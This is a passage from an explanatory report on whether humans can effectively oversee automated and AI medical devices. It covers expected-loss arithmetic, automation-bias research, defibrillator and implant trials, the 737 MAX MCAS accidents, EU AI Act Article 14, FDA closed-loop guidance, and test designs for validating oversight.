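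Supervision is better than no control if false interventions cause a loss of less than 0.14 units per action. Direct control is better than no control if waiting and wrong refusals together cause a loss of less than 0.49 units per action. It is better than supervision if this loss exceeds the loss from supervision's false interventions by less than 0.35 units per action. Designers can include staff time by adding it to k.

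If a false intervention does 10 units of harm, the supervisor can wrongly stop at most 1.4% of all actions before doing more harm than good. Since the supervisor prevents an error in only 0.14% of actions, this limit allows ten false interventions for each error prevented. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of correct actions, also at 10 units each, the refusals do about 0.30 units of harm per action. Review is then better than no control only if the waiting does less than 0.19 units of harm per action. A two-minute delay might do almost no harm for a routine scan but far more than 0.19 units for a patient whose heart has stopped.

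A single wrong refusal to follow an automated instruction can be disastrous. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. When two aircraft with this system approached each other over southern Germany in July 2002, one crew descended as instructed. The other crew also descended, although its system had told it to climb, and the aircraft collided. Designers who leave the final decision to a human have to count such cases as well as the errors that humans prevent.

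The speed of the supervisor's response has a large effect on the comparison. The following table changes only the share of detected errors that the supervisor stops in time:

| Detected errors stopped in time | Loss under supervision, before false interventions | Highest cost of false interventions at which supervision beats no control |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
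| 100% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Suppose false interventions add a loss of 0.05 units per action, and waiting and wrong refusals add 0.45. With 40% of detected errors stopped in time, the total losses are 0.70 under no control, 0.61 under supervision and 0.66 under direct control, so supervision is best. If the hospital then moves the nurses' desk so far away that nobody arrives in time, the loss under supervision rises to 0.75. Direct control is now the best option and supervision the worst, because the nurses still make false interventions but no longer prevent any errors.

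The arithmetic assumes that the human reviewer catches the same share of errors whether or not the guard has already removed some. This may well be false, since the same errors are often easy for both to catch. Suppose the reviewer could catch 70 of every 100 errors, and the guard catches 30 of those 70. The reviewer then catches only the other 40, and 30 errors get through. The loss is 0.30 instead of 0.21, the same as with the reviewer alone. If the guard instead caught exactly the 30 errors that the reviewer would miss, none would get through. The separate catch rates are compatible with any loss between 0 and 0.30, so a manufacturer has to test the guard and the reviewer together.

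The example also treats every error as equally harmful. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors but misses the fatal ones is much less useful than you would expect from that rate. A rare disaster may also barely change the average. An error that causes a loss of 1,000,000 units once in ten million actions adds only 0.1 to the expected loss per action, but a hospital may reasonably refuse to accept it.

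### Failure detection and rejected take-offs

Formal work on this kind of comparison goes back decades. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected value to decide whether a human or a machine should detect failures. Their method needs the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. With those inputs, the automation has the higher expected value if

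p·(m_H − m_A)·C_m > (1 − p)·(f_A − f_H)·C_f

Here p is the probability of a failure, m is a miss rate and f is a false alarm rate. H stands for the human and A for the automation. C_m is how much worse a miss is than a correct detection, and C_f is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing.

Suppose a person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal cases, while a machine misses 2% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the machine is the better choice only if a miss is at least 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one case in 100 is a failure, a miss need only be five times as harmful. So a machine that is the right choice for an intensive care unit could be the wrong one for a general ward where failures are rarer, even if its error rates are the same in both.

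The method has no separate term for time, but a designer can count a detection that comes too late as a miss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A hospital that cares most about preventing the worst outcomes might prefer one of these.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed a decision in which the time available shrinks every second. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue if it is at V1 or above. Crews calculate V1 for each take-off from factors such as weight and runway length.

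The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge the situation, decide and begin to stop. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 144 metres of runway in two seconds. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure. Inagaki built a probability model that allowed for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitated, and compared the expected losses after an alert.

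In this model, whether the pilot or the computer should decide depends partly on how close the aircraft is to V1. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority because there is still time to judge whether the alert is real. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki summarises the original paper as concluding that authority should pass between pilot and computer as the situation changes. The same function would then start under human control and come under no control a few seconds later.

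The result contradicts the principle, common in aviation, that a human should always have final authority. But it depends on the assumed probabilities and losses, so it doesn't show that airlines should install such a computer. A defender of the principle could argue that better displays would let pilots decide fast enough, but according to Inagaki, even a better display did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer. The usual "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and found it more effective than a conventional one.

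The best mode can also depend on what a designer measures. Inagaki describes computer simulations of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear power plant. Operators completed the task fastest, on average, when the computer announced an action and gave them a limited time to veto it. Their mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed them afterwards. A designer who values speed would choose the first arrangement, while one worried about overloaded operators might choose the second.

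### Does more automation make failures worse?

Expected-loss calculations usually treat the human's ability to catch errors as fixed, but the control mode may change it. If people become worse at handling failures when a machine does more of the work, a designer who measures their performance under direct control will overestimate how well they would supervise.

Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given kind of work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system worked,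 but they performed worse when it failed and had poorer situational awareness. The term "lumberjack effect" comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Number of experiments |
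|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situational awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 | 12 |

The correlations show the direction of the effects but not their size, so a designer can't use them directly in an expected-loss formula. The results also differed between experiments, and some showed no loss of performance after a failure.

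The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only provided information with systems that also chose an action. The average correlations were 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although not all six experiments measured the latter. This suggests that people stay better prepared to take over if they still have to work out what to do. Under direct control, a device that recommends a dose and waits for approval has already chosen the action, so its users may lose some of this benefit. Showing a nurse the glucose trend and the insulin still active in the body, without a recommended dose, might keep the nurse better prepared but would slow routine work.

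Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks, and it is unclear whether experienced professionals respond the same way. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situational awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning found no reduction in workload, though they had expected one, and no effect on how well the crews handled failures.

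In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether results from simple tasks could predict performance in complex ones. They argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that people can't deduce from laboratory data. They preferred to build design principles from observations of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer support never did. To test situational awareness, the experimenters asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings showed. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight. Only eight crews worked in each condition. The experimenters also didn't measure routine performance, so they couldn't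 compare it with performance during failures.

The small sample seriously weakens the study's claim of no effect. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. A smaller loss could still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. All four scenarios also involved a valve that stayed open, so the crews may have expected the fault after the first scenario.

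The objection that the computer support didn't fail is less convincing. Operators often have to handle a plant fault while their software keeps running, and a designer needs to know whether automation makes operators slower to notice the fault. The experiment is relevant to that question, even though it doesn't test what happens when the software gives a wrong instruction.

Other evidence from complex work also favours automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that rail signalling staff reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, but a middle level provided much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost. Disruptions in such a study are not necessarily automation failures, so the result doesn't refute the lumberjack effect either.

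Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. A manufacturer is safer assuming that people will handle failures less well when they only supervise, unless a test with its own users shows otherwise. That assumption matters most where a human has to take over. If a device can reach a safe fallback state by itself, the operator's reduced readiness contributes less to the expected loss.

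### Three kinds of defibrillator

Defibrillators are a useful test of this reasoning, because different versions perform nearly the same action under different control modes.

A semi-automatic external defibrillator waits for a rescuer to press the shock button. In 2000, Valenzuela and colleagues reported on casino security officers who used defibrillators on people whose hearts had stopped. When someone had witnessed the collapse, the first shock came an average of 4.4 minutes later. The survival rate was 74% for patients shocked within three minutes and 49% for those shocked later. Fetching and attaching the device took most of the 4.4 minutes, so pressing the button added little delay.

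The wait still lowers the patient's chance of survival, which falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute without chest compressions. A five-second pause to check and press the button therefore reduces it by about 0.6 to 0.8 points. A fully automatic version would avoid only part of this loss, because it gives a warning first. But the button lets a rescuer make sure nobody is touching the patient. An untrained rescuer can't check the device's reading of the heart rhythm, so the approval step protects bystanders far better than it protects the patient from a wrong shock.

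The wearable version is a vest for people with a temporarily high risk of cardiac arrest. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it sounds an alarm and prepares a shock, which it usually delivers within about a minute. A conscious patient can delay the shock by holding down two buttons. The vest is under supervisory control while the patient is awake and under no control once the patient passes out, unless a bystander intervenes.

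In this design, a patient's failure to respond makes the shock more likely to be correct. Someone who can hold down the buttons probably doesn't need a shock at once, while someone who has lost consciousness probably does. In most other supervised systems, an absent supervisor makes an error more likely to cause harm. The design's weakness is that a bystander who presses the buttons can hold back a shock that an unconscious patient needs.

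An implanted defibrillator operates in the no-control mode. It acts within seconds, doesn't depend on anyone being nearby, and has a narrow task inside one patient's body. It therefore belongs in the earlier table's cell for fast, predictable functions. It is only relatively predictable, though, because some harmless fast heart rhythms look like dangerous ones and a damaged wire can produce a false signal.

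Trials give some idea of how each type performs:

| Device | Time to shock | Wrong shocks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic external | 4.4 minutes from collapse in casinos | None in the Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004) | 30 survivors of 128 arrests where volunteers had defibrillators, 15 of 107 where they had only CPR training |
| Wearable, VEST trial (2018) | Usually within a minute of detection | 0.6% of patients in 90 days | 3.1% of patients died, compared with 4.9% without the vest |
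| Implanted, SCD-HeFT trial (2005) | Usually seconds after detection | About 17% of patients in nearly four years | 22% of patients died over a median of nearly four years, compared with 29% on placebo |

These figures can't show which control mode is best. The external devices treated people who had already collapsed, the vests went to people who had recently had a heart attack, and the implants went to people with long-term heart failure. The figures also cover different periods. If the wrong shocks were spread evenly over time, about 2.4% of vest wearers and 4.6% of implant patients received one each year, but patients wore the vest for only 14 hours a day on average. The vest's buttons may have prevented some wrong shocks, but the trial had no comparison group wearing vests without buttons.

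The result of the VEST trial is also less clear than it appears in the table. The main outcome was death from dangerous heart rhythms, and the difference between 1.6% in the vest group and 2.4% in the control group was not statistically significant. Of the 48 people who died in the vest group, only 12 were wearing the vest at the time. A patient who takes the vest off at night has no protection from it, whereas an implant is always in place. This is a strong practical reason to choose the implant if the risk is permanent, but it is unrelated to who controls the shock.

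The MADIT-RIT trial gives better evidence about timing, because it compared different settings of the same kind of implant. Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the implant. Conventional programming treated a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds and a faster one after 1 second. High-rate programming treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. Delayed programming waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more. The treatment could be a shock or a burst of rapid pacing, which patients often don't feel.

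| Programming | Patients who received wrong treatment | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 5% | 4.9% |

The trial followed patients for an average of 1.4 years. Both new settings clearly reduced wrong treatment by a large amount. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since only 34 patients died with conventional programming, 16 with high-rate programming and 24 with delayed programming, and the difference between delayed and conventional programming fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the patients who waited longer for treatment did not die more often or faint significantly more often. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, paid for the trial.

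This is probably because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. The share of patients given treatment that doctors classed as appropriate also fell, from 22% with conventional programming to 6% with delayed programming, which suggests that some of those treatments had been unnecessary too. The short delay in the conventional setting was based on an overestimate of the danger of waiting.

No patient or doctor used the extra seconds to intervene, so all three groups remained under no control. But the new settings cut the share of patients who received wrong treatment by at least three-quarters. A manufacturer that compares a badly timed automatic device with a well-designed approval step could easily conclude that the function needs human approval, even though a longer delay would have prevented most of the errors.

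## Rules for human control and tests that it works

European law requires the manufacturers of many AI medical devices to make human oversight possible. American guidance on devices that adjust treatment by themselves focuses on what the device does when something fails. Neither sets a minimum for how often people must stop a wrong action, and manufacturers who want to know how often people do so have to test it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of a safety case that relies on a human response nobody has tested realistically.

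### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Manufacturers can build the means of oversight into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

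| The overseer must be able to | Example for a pump that adjusts a blood pressure drug |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it | The nurse knows that the software is unproven in children |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training warns the nurse against trusting the pump by default |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows why the dose has risen |
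| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The nurse sets the dose by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button holds the dose steady and calls a doctor |

The requirement on automation bias is weak because it concerns whether overseers are aware of the bias, not whether they resist it. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

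Article 14 also requires that a person be able to interrupt the system, but it does not require the interruption to come before the harm. Cobbaert's definition of controllability includes timeliness, so a device could meet the wording of Article 14 and still be under no control in his scheme.

Article 14 requires direct control for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 contains no similar rule for a drug dose or an operation.

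### Can a function under no control comply?

A permissive reading of "effectively overseen" fits the text better than a strict one, under which a function under no control can't comply because nobody can override or stop the action before it does harm. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight also has to cover the period of use, which for an implant is several years, not each cycle of a few seconds. On the permissive reading, a doctor who can reprogram an implant or switch it off is overseeing it, although too slowly to prevent the first wrong shock.

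Even under the permissive reading, a manufacturer would have to identify some harm that the overseer can prevent, such as a second wrong shock, because the aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks. Other safeguards would have to deal with the first wrong shock.

MDCG (2025) is official guidance on medical devices, published jointly by the group of national representatives that coordinates EU device regulation and the EU's AI Board. It answers common questions, and one answer advises that the software of a highly autonomous surgical system should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to address this in its risk assessment. The advice resembles COCIR's argument about eye surgery but applies only to the critical parts of the operation, and the guidance elsewhere calls for built-in limits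 that the system cannot override.

MDCG also treats oversight as one risk control among several, subject to the usual order of priority for medical devices. Manufacturers should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on information for users. A warning in the manual about automation bias is therefore among the weakest protections a manufacturer can offer.

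The guidance is not binding, and it predates the 2026 changes to the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 14 means. If the permissive reading is right, the article does not distinguish supervisory control from no control. A pump could pass whether or not nurses can reach its stop button in time, unless the assessor asks for proof that the oversight is effective.

### When Article 14 applies to medical devices

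A medical device falls under Article 14 if it is an AI system, or contains one as a safety component, and if a notified body has to assess it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products before sale. According to the MDCG, this covers devices in risk classes IIa, IIb and III and a few in class I, such as sterile or measuring devices. It excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the exemption in device law. A product for "wellness" may also fall outside it, because the manufacturer's stated purpose largely decides whether something counts as a medical device (Ebers, 2024, *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*).

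The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Article 14 therefore probably does not cover a defibrillator or insulin pump that only follows rules written by people, even if the device acts without anyone's approval.

The requirements for high-risk devices do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The two institutions cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

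Many devices will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. A pump that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 14.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where other EU product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the AI Act's own requirements can be limited. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers, which is in Article 26.

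That second duty has no counterpart in device law. *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, by the lawyers Thiermann and Goehl, explains that the EU's Medical Device Regulation places no duties on users, whereas the AI Act makes the hospital responsible for giving overseers the competence, training and authority they need. This matters for supervisory control because a manufacturer can supply a good alarm but can't decide how many nurses are on the ward at night.

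The arrangement may change again under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025), which would simplify device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Thiermann and Goehl, it would take medical devices out of most of the AI Act. The Omnibus, a separate law, left them in. The two lawyers expect human oversight to remain a core principle for AI devices whether or not the proposal passes, and advise manufacturers to design for it.

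Notified bodies will check compliance with Article 14 as part of the ordinary device assessment, but for classes IIa and IIb they review the technical documents of only representative devices, so they may not examine every claim of oversight. MDCG states that the AI Act requires manufacturers to validate human oversight, but leaves the choice of method open.

### American guidance on closed-loop devices

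In September 2023, after a draft in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance for devices that are meant to act alone. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust treatment to control it. One example is a ventilator that changes the oxygen supply in response to the patient's blood oxygen. The recommendations are not binding, and they apply whether the software uses fixed rules or machine learning.

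The FDA does not expect a clinician to approve each adjustment, but it does ask how the device behaves when a sensor fails, a patient responds unusually to the drug, or the loop can no longer run. Manufacturers should plan a fallback mode for such cases and test the device on the bench, with computer models of patients and, where necessary, in animals and people. The guidance also covers human factors, including automation bias and the loss of skill among staff who no longer adjust the treatment themselves.

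The international standard IEC 60601-1-10, published in 2007 and amended in 2013 and 2020, takes a similar approach. It concentrates on how engineers develop such a controller. They have to specify how it responds to disturbances, provide a fallback mode, and verify and validate the whole loop.

The American approach is easier to apply to no control, because it covers things the manufacturer can design. Its weakness is the fallback mode, which often ends with an alarm and a person taking over. If a ventilator returns control of the oxygen setting to a nurse, the patient is safe only if the nurse arrives in time and understands why the device stopped controlling it. Article 14 covers that person directly. Following both sets of rules gives better protection than following either alone, but the manufacturer still has to find out whether the nurse will succeed.

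### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing assumed that pilots would be able to keep control of the 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, or cut the electric power to the system that produced it. But if they only countered the push, MCAS could start another five seconds after they released the switches.

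This was supervisory control, and Boeing's safety assessment depended on it. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately, and use an existing emergency procedure if it continued. According to an internal document that a US House of Representatives committee described in 2020, the typical reaction time was four seconds, and a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator.

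The crews faced a much more confusing situation than Boeing had assumed. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column from take-off onwards, as well as warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS's nose-down movements more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, who countered them less strongly and lost control. The Ethiopian crew did cut the electric power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the power came back on.

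The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's tests in September 2019. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not experience the shaking column and other warnings that would accompany the nose-down movement. The NTSB found that the crews of the two accident flights, and of an earlier Lion Air flight that survived the same fault, had not responded as Boeing assumed. It recommended that safety assessments account for every alert a fault can produce, and that the Federal Aviation Administration develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

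Indonesia's investigators of the Lion Air crash similarly found that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, and that Boeing had relied on them in accepting a design with a single sensor.

Some of the blame may lie with the crews. The Ethiopian pilots left the engines at take-off thrust, which made the aircraft faster and the manual wheel harder to turn, and the NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But a safety case has to hold for the pilots an airline employs. If ordinary crews make such mistakes when they face several alarms at once, a realistic test should have revealed the problem.

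Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Airlines also had to give pilots new training. Most of the added protection against a false reading comes from automatic limits that do not depend on how quickly a pilot reacts.

### Testing supervisory control

Suppose a manufacturer claims that nurses can supervise the blood pressure pump. The tester first chooses a fault and works out the available time. For example, a kink in the line to the pressure sensor could make the reading too low, so the software raises the dose when it shouldn't. If the patient's true pressure could cause lasting harm two minutes after the first visible sign, the available time is 120 seconds.

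The tester should create the fault at its source. If the tester simply makes the pump run too fast, as Boeing moved the tail surface, the nurse sees a correct pressure reading and an obvious error. If the tester kinks the line instead, the screen shows a low pressure and a pump that seems to be correcting it, so the nurse has to notice that the patient's other signs don't match.

The test needs a simulated ward, because testing on real patients could endanger them. The nurses should come from ordinary wards and night shifts and have only the training that real users will get. They should look after several patients and have no warning of when a fault will occur. Each nurse should face only one fault, because people respond faster the second time. Some sessions should contain no fault, so that the tester can count false interventions.

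For each fault, the tester records whether the nurse noticed it, what the nurse did, and how many seconds passed from the first sign until the pump responded. A trial succeeds only if the nurse takes the correct action within the available time. Stopping the drug completely might be fast but wrong, because the patient's blood pressure could collapse. A nurse who never responds counts as a failure, and leaving that nurse out of the results would make the average look better than it is.

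The reasoning used earlier for error-free samples also gives n, the number of trials needed to claim at least 95% success with 95% confidence:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ 58.4

So the claim needs 59 timely successes in 59 trials. A tester who allows a few failures needs more trials and has to set the number in advance. Otherwise, anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad product.

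| Failures allowed | Trials needed to claim 90% | Trials needed to claim 95% | Trials needed to claim 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A good product is more likely to pass the larger tests. If nurses' true success rate is 99%, the pump has a 55% chance of passing the test with 59 trials, a 76% chance with 93 and an 87% chance with 124.

The times are worth keeping even though the pass mark uses only successes and failures. Suppose every nurse eventually takes the correct action, and the times follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of 60 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The average time is about 68 seconds, well under the 120-second limit. But about 8% of nurses take too long, so the pump has less than a 1% chance of passing all 59 trials. With the same spread, the manufacturer would have to cut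 the median to about 37 seconds to raise the success rate to 99%. The recorded times also show which step causes most of the delay.

If each nurse does one two-hour session, testing 59 faults takes 118 hours of nurses' time, plus the sessions without a fault. That is a modest amount of time for testing a device that can kill. The result still somewhat overstates how well nurses would do in practice, because people in a study expect something to happen, and it applies only to the faults and the kind of ward that the tester chose.

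### Testing direct control and no control

Under direct control, the test should measure whether reviewers catch errors. Testers can do this by planting errors among real proposals. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a test with 59 planted errors needs 2,950 cases, which take about 98 hours to review at two minutes each.

Engineers also have to test that the device waits for approval. They can cut the network connection during a request, let an approval expire, or send the same approval twice, and check that the pump delivers nothing it shouldn't. They should time the reviewers too, because even a correct approval is a failure if it arrives after the patient has come to harm.

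Under no control, engineers test the guard and the fallback state by injecting faults, such as a frozen sensor, a slow drift or a loss of power. They check whether the guard reacts before harm occurs and whether the device reaches its fallback state. If the guard and the AI share any sensor, engineers must send the false reading to both. Computers can run thousands of these tests, enough to support a stronger claim about reliability. By the same calculation as before, 2,995 tests without a failure support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

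That figure is only as accurate as the simulation and the list of faults, and both omit faults that nobody thought of. If the fallback state also needs a person, the manufacturer has to test whether a nurse reliably arrives in time, as with supervisory control.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 offers a structure for these rules and tests. It states in its introduction that people can test how effective control is, and that such testing takes into account how the transfer of control is designed. The published outline of its ninth clause separates verification from validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in use.

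| Part of the clause | Example for the blood pressure pump |
|---|---|
| Functional testing for controllability | Does the stop button hold the dose? |
| Non-functional testing for controllability | How quickly does it do so when the software is overloaded? |
| Validation | Do nurses stop a wrong dose in time? |
| Retrospective validation | Do records from real wards support the claim? |

The examples are illustrations that the specification does not require. Annexes give sample documents for recording the results of verification and validation. Separating the two is useful because a manufacturer can easily verify that a button works and then claim that it has validated human control. Boeing's cut-out switches worked, but the assumption about the people who had to use them was wrong.

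### Checking control after release

A test covers the staff, the software and the ward at one time, and all three change. Ebers notes that small changes, even those regulators have allowed in advance, can add up until an AI device no longer performs as it did when it was certified, and recommends regular audits for devices that may change. The same applies to staff, since a hospital that halves its night staff changes the control mode even if the software stays the same.

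Manufacturers will have some of the data they need, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and manufacturers to monitor the systems after sale. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. For human control, the useful measures are the time from each alarm to the response, the share of interventions that were false, and how often the guard acted or the device entered its fallback state.

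The number of overrides means little by itself. If nurses override a pump less often, the pump may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking it. Surprise drills can distinguish the two. Suppose a hospital runs 20 simulated faults every three months. The chance of two or more failures is 2% if nurses still succeed 99% of the time, but 61% if their success rate has fallen to 90%. Two failures would therefore be a reasonable signal to investigate and repeat the full test.

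### The dispute over mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that by promising a human check, the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

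Manheim and Homewood make a related complaint that the AI Act presents oversight as effective without evidence and leaves standards bodies to work out what would make it so. They write that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that having a human in the loop can work, but want a substantive argument that it does so in the particular system.

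Critics also worry about who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb responsibility for a system they barely control. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case fits Elish's description only in part, because the operator had been watching a television show.

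Defenders of oversight can reply that Article 14 is meant to work alongside the Act's separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and robustness. It is aimed especially at the risks that remain after manufacturers have met those requirements. A person may also notice a problem that an automatic guard can't detect because its designers didn't foresee it, such as a pump connected to the wrong patient.

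Others accept much of the criticism and try to define what effective oversight requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Johann Laux (2023) proposes institutions that treat overseers as fallible and check their work. These replies make the requirement more precise, but they don't show that overseers in hospitals meet it.

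Green's evidence on automation bias also applies to medicine, where the experiments with doctors had similar results. His second objection applies less well, because a medical device needs clinical evidence before sale, whether or not a person oversees it, while many of the policies he studied let an agency adopt an algorithm with little proof that it worked.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and results to public review before adoption. The first two steps could apply to a medical device without much change. Green's approach differs from Article 14 mainly in what should happen when oversight fails its test. Suppose nurses respond too late in 5 of the pump's 59 trials. Under Green's approach, the manufacturer could no longer count the nurses as a safeguard, and would have to show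 that the pump is safe enough without them or withdraw it. Article 14 sets no success rate, so the same pump might still comply unless a notified body decided that 54 timely responses out of 59 was not effective oversight.
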